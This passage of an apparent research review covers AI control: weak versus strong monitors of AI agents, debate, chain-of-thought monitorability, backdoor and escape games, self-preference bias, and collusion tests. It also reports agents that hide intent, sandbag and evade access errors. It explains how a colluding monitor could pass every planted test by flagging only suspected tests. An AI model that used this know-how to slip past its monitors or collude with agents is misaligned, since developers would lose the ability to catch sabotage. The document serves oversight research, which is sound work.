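Few of the experiments on training, combining and escalating varied how much weaker the monitor was than the agent. This matters to a developer who trusts only weak models, because a technique narrows the gap between weak and strong monitors only if the weak ones gain more. Suppose a technique raises a strong monitor's catch rate from 70% to 90% and a weak monitor's from 40% to 45%. The weak monitor has improved, but the developer now gives up 45 percentage points by not using the strong one, up from 30.

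### Questioning and debate

*No One Monitor Fits All*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, compares five monitoring strategies across five models and two types of agent task. In direct monitoring, a model reads the session and judges it. Other strategies involve interrogation or debate between models. In blind debate, the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the session.

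GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. The older GPT-4o did much better with blind debate, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less from every strategy. So GPT-4o, the middle of the three in ability, benefited most.

More context sometimes made judges worse. On tasks where agents could cheat to get a good score, the agent's reasoning misled the judges. Blind debate had the best average performance across the five models, perhaps because the judge didn't see the agent's excuses. But a blind judge depends on the debaters to bring up the evidence, so the debaters still have to do the hard work of reading the session.

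*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above a certain threshold of ability. It also reports that debate doesn't significantly beat asking a weak judge directly unless the debaters have information the judge lacks.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to help on code and logic problems. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three most capable of the five pairings met both conditions and benefited. In the other two, the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and debate had no effect. A single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, so a developer could use single critiques, which take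 less compute, to test whether a particular weak monitor benefits.

Results with people may not carry over to weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a study with 507 participants, debate helped people correct their judgments. Weaker language models had no comparable gain in most settings, and their accuracy sometimes fell.

By contrast, Kale and colleagues found in 2025 that a weaker model could monitor a stronger agent when the monitoring was arranged well, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They compared monitors that read a session whole, in sequence or through a hierarchy of monitors, and found that this arrangement mattered more than how much the monitor was told.

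### Missing information and missing understanding

Whether a weak monitor benefits from help depends on why it fails. Suppose an agent runs a script that weakens a firewall, and the monitor sees only that the script finished without errors. The monitor lacks information, so showing it the script may be enough. If the monitor has the script but can't work out what the script does, showing it more of the record may not help.

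Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this precise for monitors that read an agent's reasoning. Let X be the agent's prompt, Z its written reasoning and Y what the monitor has to find out, such as whether the agent cheated. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. For an ideal monitor, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most

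√(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

If the mutual information is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), the gain is at most ten percentage points. If the mutual information is zero, the reasoning contains nothing useful about Y for even a better monitor to find.

A real monitor also falls short of the ideal one for two reasons. First, it may misread the agent's reasoning and wrongly predict what the agent will do. Anwar and colleagues call this the "information gap", a confusing name here because the information is present. Second, it may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it is misconduct. They call this "elicitation error" and expect it to be the larger problem with current models. A more capable monitor, or one with more time to reason, can reduce elicitation error. Using the agent's own model to predict its actions would remove the misreading, but the monitor would then be no more trustworthy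 than the agent.

### What a correct answer does for a weak monitor

An experiment with physics problems shows how unevenly extra information can help. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to find errors in 237 worked solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. Three leading models had written the solutions and made the errors naturally.

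When given the correct answer, the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of these solutions, though it had been barely better than chance at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. The far stronger Claude Fable 5 flagged 99%. The gap between the two models nearly disappeared because they only had to compare each solution's answer with the correct one.

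Other solutions reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The monitors flagged 8 points fewer of these when they knew the answer, with a confidence interval from 20 fewer to 3 more. They still had to follow the physics, and knowing the answer didn't help them do that. Sabotage often resembles this case, since an agent can complete its task correctly and do harm along the way. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 24 such solutions, and the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them.

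Extra information can also make monitors worse if it is wrong. When seven monitors were given a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, they flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the flawed solutions than with the true answer, and did worse than with no answer. Even Fable 5, a strong monitor, flagged 19% with the false answer, down from 83% without an answer. An agent that can tamper with a monitor's inputs could exploit this.

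### Evidence that weak monitors overlook

A tester needs to know how well a perfect monitor could do to tell whether a real one missed evidence or had none to find. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, estimated this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads. They replayed an agent's work until it read the planted instructions, let it begin to reason, stopped it partway, and then had it continue four times from that point.

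If all four continuations obey the attacker, the agent's reasoning so far has probably largely settled the outcome. If two obey and two don't, nobody could reliably predict the outcome from that text. The share that obey therefore gives a score to compare real monitors against.

Monitors built on cheaper models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without a reasoning step, fell significantly short of this standard in all 15 comparisons. They mostly judged how risky the situation was in general, not what the agent was deciding in that run. Three stronger monitors read the same text and fell short in only 3 of 18 comparisons, so the weaker monitors' problem was understanding the text.

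One of the stronger monitors was also DeepSeek-v4-flash, but it reasoned before answering. This suggests that extra thinking time can make up for some lack of ability, although Jia and colleagues added the stronger monitors only after seeing the weaker ones fail. The main agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the cheaper monitors were not clearly weaker than the agent. They might do worse at monitoring a far more capable agent.

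Changing the monitor's input also helped. Jia and colleagues gave a judge the actions from the four continuations, which showed what the agent was likely to do, so the judge didn't have to infer it from the reasoning. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never fell significantly short, even though it wasn't told which instruction the attacker had planted.

Some failures have neither cause. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before acting, only 62% of the variation in whether it obeyed planted instructions was fixed by the time it read them. The rest depended on reasoning it hadn't done yet, and a monitor that runs at that point can't detect a decision the agent hasn't made.

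### Hints that do some of the work

Help can reach weak monitors if it spares them a difficult inference. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried this on their six weak monitors. Each monitor works in two stages: an extractor reads the whole session and picks out suspicious steps, and an evaluator scores those steps. The researchers added three kinds of hints, mostly produced by ordinary programs:

- Links between steps that involve the same file or other resource, such as a step that writes a script and a much later one that runs it.
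- Warnings from security scanners about things like exposed passwords and firewall changes.
- A list of what the task permits, which GPT-4.1-mini writes from the user's request, with a note wherever the agent goes beyond it.

The weakest monitors gained most. The hints raised their AUROC by up to 0.21, compared with up to 0.07 for the more capable ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the catch rate rose by up to 19 percentage points for very weak monitors and up to 8 for somewhat stronger ones. *No One Monitor Fits All* reports the opposite pattern, possibly because the help was of a different kind. A weak judge has to evaluate a debater's argument, whereas a hint can simply state that, for example, step 40 runs the file from step 6.

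But the weakest monitors started with the most room to improve, and they remained weak. On a smaller test set, GPT-4.1-mini with hints caught 18% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%, and Qwen3.6-Flash caught 51%. The hints may also suit this test unusually well, because the scanners' rules cover changes to firewalls and user privileges, and the test's four kinds of sabotage include weakening a firewall and gaining extra privileges.

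The hints corrected about a quarter of the 1,200 misses the researchers had sorted. In the remaining misses, the monitors had nearly always noticed the harmful action, then accepted an excuse for it or scored it too low. The model's ability mattered most when judging the action. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3.6-Flash as the extractor closed 21% of the AUROC gap between the two models, while replacing only the evaluator closed 84%.

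Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried adding a description of how the agent might be deceiving the monitor. The tone of the description had opposite effects on weak and stronger monitors.

| Tone of the added description | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 18% | 51% | 43% |
| Neutral | 31% | 47% | 42% |
| Measured | 16% | 58% | 54% |
| Sceptical | 14% | 56% | 60% |

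These are catch rates at a false alarm rate of 5%. The test had only 200 harmless sessions, so ten of them determine the threshold, and differences of a few points mean little. But a sceptical description raised GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate by 17 points and did not improve GPT-4.1-mini's. A developer who tested wordings on a strong monitor could therefore choose the wrong one for a weak monitor.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning

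The agent's chain of thought once looked like the best source of help for a weak monitor. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described an experiment in which a weaker model monitored a stronger one by reading its reasoning. If the agent writes down that it intends to cheat, the monitor can catch it without having to detect the cheating in the code. But they also found, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recounts, that training the agent against the monitor taught it to hide its intent.

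Later models have made this source less dependable even where no one trained them to hide anything from a monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, review what developers have disclosed:

- OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has much more control over what it writes.
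- Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its written reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview had.
- Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, but says that its reasoning is still legible and informative. After accounting for length, Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model that can control its reasoning may never use that ability to deceive. The developers also ran most of these tests themselves, using different methods, so their results are hard to compare or verify.

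These changes affect weak monitors in different ways. If an agent solves a task without writing any reasoning, strong and weak monitors lose the same text. If it writes in a compressed style that people struggle to follow, a strong monitor may still understand it when a weak one can't. Agents may already be writing this way. In a report on one misaligned agent, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the reasoning of the agent's sub-agents. Davies and Bearman suggest this was probably because readers would have found the original hard to follow.

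*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggested giving monitors more computing time or letting them question the agent. The DeepSeek result is modest evidence that more time helps. Questioning the agent looks less promising for the weakest monitors, given how little GPT-4o-mini gained in *No One Monitor Fits All*. The monitor must also judge whether the agent's answers are honest. OpenAI has since developed monitorability evaluations, and its system cards now compare monitors that read only actions, only reasoning, or both. Repeating that comparison with monitors of different strengths would show which ones still benefit from reading the reasoning.

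### Rating overseers like chess players

Results for a few monitors don't show how oversight changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approached this question by having 14 language models play games against each other. In each game, an overseer called the Guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. Each model receives an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

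p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one that is 400 behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers. They model the relation as a line that is flat for models too weak to play, rises with ability, and flattens again when further ability stops helping. If Houdini's line is steeper than the Guard's, oversight gets harder as both models improve by the same amount.

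The game closest to sabotage monitoring is Backdoor Code. Houdini receives a working program and must add a hidden fault that makes the program give a wrong answer for one particular input. Houdini lists five ideas, picks one, rewrites the program and names the input that triggers the fault. The altered program must still pass its original tests. Houdini has up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor, and if all five fail, the Guard wins. Otherwise the researchers remove the comments from the code, the Guard judges it five times, and the majority verdict counts.

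Stronger models did much better as Houdini and only a little better as Guard. Their gains as Houdini came from producing working backdoors more often, not from hiding them better, so the ratings exaggerate how much harder detection became. Suppose a weak Houdini makes a working backdoor for 40% of programs and a strong one for 80%, and the Guard misses 30% of working backdoors from either. Houdini's share of wins rises from 12% to 24%, which adds about 146 points to its rating, even though the Guard still catches 70% of working backdoors.

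The other games were Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion. In Debate, the Guard is the judge. In Wargames, one model role-plays an AI trying to escape from a company and another tries to stop it. The last column below shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the initial Guard's.

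| Game | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both, the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the Guard, not Houdini | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps Houdini much more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the Guard, hardly helps Houdini | 9.4% |

A judge that guesses is right half the time, which makes Debate's figure less encouraging. The figures are also extrapolations, because the 14 models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis didn't win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The estimate of 10% comes from extending the fitted lines to models nobody tested.

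### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table already allow for a chain of overseers, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on up to the target. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

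Suppose the target is 1,000 points above the initial Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With n equal steps, each Guard faces a Houdini that is 1000/n points more able, so the Guard's lead is 600 − 1000/n points.

| Steps | Guard's lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
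|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |

Five steps do far better than one, but with ten steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. The benefit of adding steps also depends on how much advantage the Guard has when both sides are equally able. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if neither side has an advantage. A developer would therefore need to know which side has the advantage in real sabotage before building a chain.

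The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. If one kind of sabotage fools every overseer in the chain, passing the early steps is weak evidence about the later ones. Each step in the chain also requires more than monitoring. A Guard that finds a backdoor stops one attack but doesn't make Houdini more trustworthy. To promote Houdini to overseer, the developer would have to use that success to change Houdini's goals, then be able to check that the change had worked.

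## Using a stronger monitor that may not be trustworthy

A developer who can't make a weak monitor as capable as the agent can use a monitor that already is, as OpenAI does when it has a capable model review its agents' work. A strong monitor can follow a complicated program and judge whether an excuse makes sense, which Ben-Levi and colleagues' weak monitors often failed to do even with hints.

However, a developer can't show that such a model is unable to scheme. The model closest to the agent in ability is often another copy of it or a related model from the same company. It may share the agent's aims and almost certainly shares some of its blind spots.

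### Three explanations for a low score

Suppose a copy of the agent's own model reads the session with the trimmed safety benchmark and gives it a 2 out of 10. The monitor may mistake keeping the easier version of each duplicate question for sensible data cleaning. This is shared error, which would also occur if another company's model had written the script. The monitor may instead be lenient without planning to be, because the script resembles its own work or because the prompt presents the script as its own. It may also recognise the cheating and deliberately let it pass, which is collusion.

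| Cause | What the tester does | Why the other tests fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Compares scores with labels that are known to be correct | Changing the apparent author makes no difference |
| Unintended leniency | Keeps the action the same and changes who seems to have done it | A low score alone could be an honest mistake |
| Collusion | Mixes known misconduct into real work | A colluding monitor could score correctly whenever it suspects a test |

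These problems also need different remedies. Shared error calls for a different monitor, although even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes. A new prompt may fix leniency. If a monitor colludes, the developer has to stop relying on it and worry about every agent built on the same model.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

The early experiments on leniency used models that grade text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. It chose the better summary and, in a separate task, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

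The models disagreed about whose summaries were better. If two models agreed, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries being better would add up to 100%, but the total was higher for every pair in the experiment. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 50% chance, the total is 120%. Totals above 100% could also occur if the models have different tastes and each writes the kind of summary it rates highly.

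Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose in proportion. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggested a simpler explanation. To judge an answer, a model in effect answers the question again, so a second copy tends to repeat the first one's mistake and mark it correct.

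A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified preference from bias and found that much of the preference in capable models was justified. But when the stronger models were wrong, they were more biased towards their own answers than weaker models were.

A judge that can't solve a problem may pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it, so even a preference for its own wrong answer isn't necessarily leniency. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took questions that the judge had answered badly and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's bad answer, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference.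 Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the bias that earlier methods would have reported remained. On Panickssery and colleagues' two sets of articles, GPT-4 was harder on its own inferior summaries than on other models', by 18 and 23 percentage points.

The bias that was left tended to be larger in bigger models, which is awkward for anyone who wants a strong monitor. These are results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

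| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answer | Preference for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

The two largest judges made few mistakes, so their figures rest on only 58 and 50 questions. Shared error could also still explain the difference, because the other model may have chosen a different wrong answer that the judge found less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so the wording or reasoning of the judge's own answer seems to matter.

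In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, so hiding the names doesn't protect against it. Detailed marking criteria don't remove the bias either, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) also found. The medical judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers, so using a sibling model instead of a copy wouldn't have helped. However, the comparison with outside judges can't show whether a judge was lenient or made the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer.

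### Monitors that judge their own actions

A monitor usually scores one action instead of choosing between two answers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether the monitor's score depends on where the action appears in the conversation. In the baseline, the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the second format, the action appears as the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for the rating. In the third, the model acts and rates its action in a single response.

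In one experiment, a model rated patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the model rated its own previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. That means the monitor ranked a faulty patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in the baseline and 11% in the single response. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for faulty patches, which are the ones a monitor has to catch.

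In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. In another experiment, this change of format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reliably help.

Just stating who had written the code usually moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Ratings shifted most when the model had produced the action itself and the conversation presented it as the model's own. When a model rated another model's patches in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on ready-made examples could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use.

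The developer can easily reduce this leniency by copying the record into a new conversation. An accompanying post, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, reports that models showed little leniency towards their own code when nothing in the format suggested they had written it. The experiments were short and simple, though, so they don't show what happens when a monitor reads a long session full of its own working habits.

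Khullar and colleagues point out that these models were very unlikely to be scheming, yet the result looked much like collusion. A developer who finds that a monitor is lenient toward its own model therefore can't conclude that the monitor is colluding. Even a monitor shown not to be scheming might fail to report its own model's misconduct.

### A developer's test for favouritism

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether Claude models favour other Claude models when reviewing agents' work. The reviewers scored artificial sessions, some of which contained misconduct such as an agent giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic attributed each session it showed them to either Claude or another company's model, but a small Claude model that was not among the reviewers had produced them all.

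Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more lenient scores to sessions labelled as Claude's, especially when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured those sessions by less than 0.2 points out of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1, which wasn't significantly different from zero. *The Quiet Bundling*, an independent study using 25 short programs, also found no meaningful sign that coding agents give higher marks to code labelled as their own company's.

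These results are reassuring only about labels, which had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments even where the bias was large. Anthropic also deliberately chose sessions that the reviewers hadn't written, so a model could pass this test and still be lenient towards work it recognises. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports significantly less self-serving bias but has no separate section on favouritism between models.

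*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an intermediate release, notes that the evaluators may share errors. Most of them come from the same model family, so they may agree only because they make the same assumptions.

### Planting known cases

A test for collusion has to look like ordinary work. The developer mixes sessions known to contain misconduct in with the real ones and counts how many of the known cases the monitor fails to flag.

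Suppose the monitor misses a share m of such cases, independently of each other. The probability that it misses none of n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 300 cases, a monitor that misses 2% would get through without a miss only about 0.2% of the time. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which a perfect result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A perfect score on 60 planted cases gives a bound of about 5%, and a perfect score on 3,000 gives about 0.1%. With 300 cases, one miss raises the bound to 1.6% and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

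O'Reilly's *Case Summary* gives the rule's conditions, which include independent events and a constant probability. Planted cases can easily fail to be independent. If a developer makes 300 cases by varying ten scripts, and the monitor's verdict depends only on the script, the test has only ten independent cases and the bound is 26%.

The planted cases must also resemble real misconduct, because the 1% applies only to the kinds of sabotage the developer planted, in the same proportions. An agent may do something else.

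The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor must be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. A colluding monitor could pass every test, however many cases the developer planted, by reporting any sabotage that might be a test and letting through only the cases it was sure were real. If it could be sure about a fifth of the real cases, it would let that fifth through and still have a perfect test record. A monitor that could never be sure would have to behave like an honest one.

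It helps that real sabotage is rare. If a million sessions include 100 harmful ones and 300 planted ones, three out of four cases of apparent sabotage are tests. To check whether anything gives the planted cases away, a developer can have a different model try to tell them apart from real traffic, much as McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to spot altered code.

A monitor may also miss misconduct because it didn't understand the case. A miss is stronger evidence of collusion or leniency if the same model flagged the same misconduct when a different agent seemed responsible, or if a much weaker monitor caught it.

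### Comparing scores with a trusted monitor

The developer can use a weaker, trusted monitor to check the strong one on real sessions, where nobody knows the right answer. Both monitors score the same sessions, and a person reads those that the trusted monitor flags and the strong one clears.

Suppose a million sessions include 100 harmful ones, and the strong monitor deliberately clears 20 of them. The single monitor from the earlier worked example catches 37% of sabotage at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it would flag about seven of the 20. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, most of which the strong monitor would rightly clear. A person who read a random 200 of the sessions on which the two monitors disagree would have only about a 14% chance of finding one of the seven. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the single monitor would flag about two of the 20, but there would be only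 some 500 disagreements, few enough for a person to read them all.

Average scores can reveal a pattern without any reading. Suppose the trusted monitor gives agents from two companies the same average score, but the strong monitor scores agents built on its own model 0.7 points lower than the others. That would be a reason to investigate but not proof, because the strong monitor may judge its own model's unusual but harmless code more accurately.

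This check is weaker than planting because a trusted monitor can only flag what it can detect. If it misses a subtle backdoor that the strong monitor also passes, the two monitors agree and the check doesn't reveal it, even though subtle backdoors are the reason for using a strong monitor.

Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview shows both the use and the limits of a weaker monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 1,000 records of capability tests for signs that Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed. Researchers then read the twenty records, or parts of records, with raised scores. They judged that one showed deliberate underperformance and that another had confused Sonnet because it saw only part of a long record. Estimating how many cases Sonnet missed would require a random audit of the records it cleared, because reading the flagged ones can't show this.

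### The case for using both

The argument for pairing a trusted monitor with a stronger, untrusted one is that the stronger one catches sabotage the trusted one can't understand, while the trusted one still provides a check if the stronger one colludes. For this to work, a flag from either monitor must be enough to send a session to a person. Averaging their scores would let a low score from the stronger monitor cancel the trusted one's warning, and a cascade that gave the stronger monitor the final decision would let it clear every session.

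Even with the right rule, adding the second monitor means each monitor catches less when review time is limited. Suppose that at a false alarm rate of 1%, the trusted monitor catches 37% and the strong one, if honest, catches 80%. If the pair may raise false alarms on only 1% of sessions in total, each can raise them on 0.5%. Under the normal distributions used earlier, the trusted monitor then catches 28% and an honest strong monitor catches 72%.

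| Design | Strong monitor honest | Strong monitor colludes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitor alone | 37% | 37% |
| Both, with the false alarms split | at least 72% | 28% |

Adding the strong monitor gains at least 35 points if it is honest and loses 9 if it colludes. On a simple average, it is worth adding unless the probability of collusion is above about 80%. But this assumes harmful sessions are equally common whether the monitor is honest or colludes. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and would collude, the agent is probably also more inclined to sabotage. If sabotage were ten times as common in that case, the break-even probability would fall to 28%.

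Nobody can measure that probability directly. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals, and rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible." But in simulated deployments, Anthropic has seen failures, including a model mislabelling a transcript. On current evidence, adding the strong monitor looks worthwhile. The greater danger is that a developer who counts on catching 72% will let agents do things that would be reckless if it caught only 28%.

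### Good behaviour during tests

The main objection is that a model capable enough to be useful may also be capable enough to notice a test, and there is evidence that recent models can. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell evaluations from real use even when it doesn't say so. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the later model voiced such suspicions more often than its recent predecessors. Claude Opus 5 voiced them less often, for reasons Anthropic calls unclear, but analysis of its internal activity found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it. If a monitor doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore poor evidence that it didn't notice.

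One reply is that a test of a monitor is easier to disguise than a test of an agent. To test an agent, a developer has to build a convincing workplace that responds to whatever the agent does. A monitor only reads a finished record, so the developer can take a real session, change the few steps that matter, and send it through the same channel as the other records. The developer can also insert confirmed cases of real misconduct, although these are biased towards sabotage that someone was able to catch.

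The other reply is that a pair of monitors doesn't depend entirely on the test, because the trusted monitor still catches its 28% even if the strong one is untrustworthy and passed every check.

Both replies are reasonable, but they apply only to misconduct that a developer can imitate or a weak monitor can recognise. A capable agent might find a form of sabotage that nobody has thought to plant and that the trusted monitor can't follow. A colluding monitor could then be confident that the case was real rather than planted. A perfect record on 300 planted cases is therefore a reason to keep using a strong monitor, but not to take review time away from the trusted one.

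## Monitoring systems that developers run today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI models to monitor the agents that work inside their companies, so each has had to decide how capable a monitor should be and how far to trust it. These decisions are important because some of these agents can access company systems and read the code of the safeguards meant to restrain them. Nearly everything known about the monitors comes from the companies' own accounts, often as reported in the press.

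### OpenAI's system of March 2026

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system that OpenAI made public in March. When an agent finished a session, GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole record, including the chain of thought, the tool calls and their outputs. Within 30 minutes, it gave the session a category and a severity level. People saw only the suspicious sessions, which went to staff who handle safety oversight and security incidents.

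The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI's system card of the same name describes as the latest reasoning model in the GPT-5 series. It was therefore about as capable as the strongest agents it watched, and in many sessions it was probably monitoring another copy of itself. OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, on the same sessions.

Over five months, this system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. In one case OpenAI described, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload (the part of an attack that does the damage) in small steps, so that no single step looked wrong, before it settled on an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the workarounds. Rewriting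 the instructions made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

### What an absence of severe alerts can show

OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. No session reached that level, but how reassuring this is depends on t, the chance that the monitor gives a truly severe session the highest level. If there were N such sessions and the monitor judged each independently, the chance that none of them received the highest level is (1 − t)ᴺ. With t at 80%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of two severe sessions would have received it. With t at 10%, there could have been 28 severe sessions and still a 5% chance that none did, and with t at 1%, there could have been almost 300 with the same 5% chance.

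The tens of millions of other sessions don't help estimate t. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much misconduct the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

The small number of alerts doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor is accurate either, because a very strict threshold would also produce few alerts. If the total was 20 million sessions, 1,000 alerts amount to one session in 20,000, or 0.005%. If scores are normally distributed, a monitor that catches 80% of sabotage at a false alarm rate of 1% catches only 23% at a false alarm rate of 0.005%. OpenAI's monitor may be far better than that, and the normal curve may fit badly so far out in the tail.

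The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported, which is some evidence about how often it misses misconduct. If employees had reported 30 cases, and those were a random sample of all misconduct, catching all 30 would put the monitor's miss rate below about 10%, at 95% confidence. But employees report what they notice, which is probably also the misconduct that is easiest for a monitor to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

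OpenAI would see no severe alerts if no agent were scheming, but it would also see none if agents were scheming and a monitor built on the same model colluded with them by not reporting it. The missing alerts are therefore almost no help in choosing between these two explanations, though they are evidence against agents scheming clumsily in front of an honest monitor. Older models also read the sessions, which gives some protection against collusion as long as they can follow what the newer agents are doing.

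### The four layers of October 2026

By the summer, some of OpenAI's agents were working on much longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for such work failed during limited internal use in ways that no pre-deployment evaluation had captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded the monitoring system considerably. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes the resulting cascade of four layers, numbered 0 to 3, with people at the end.

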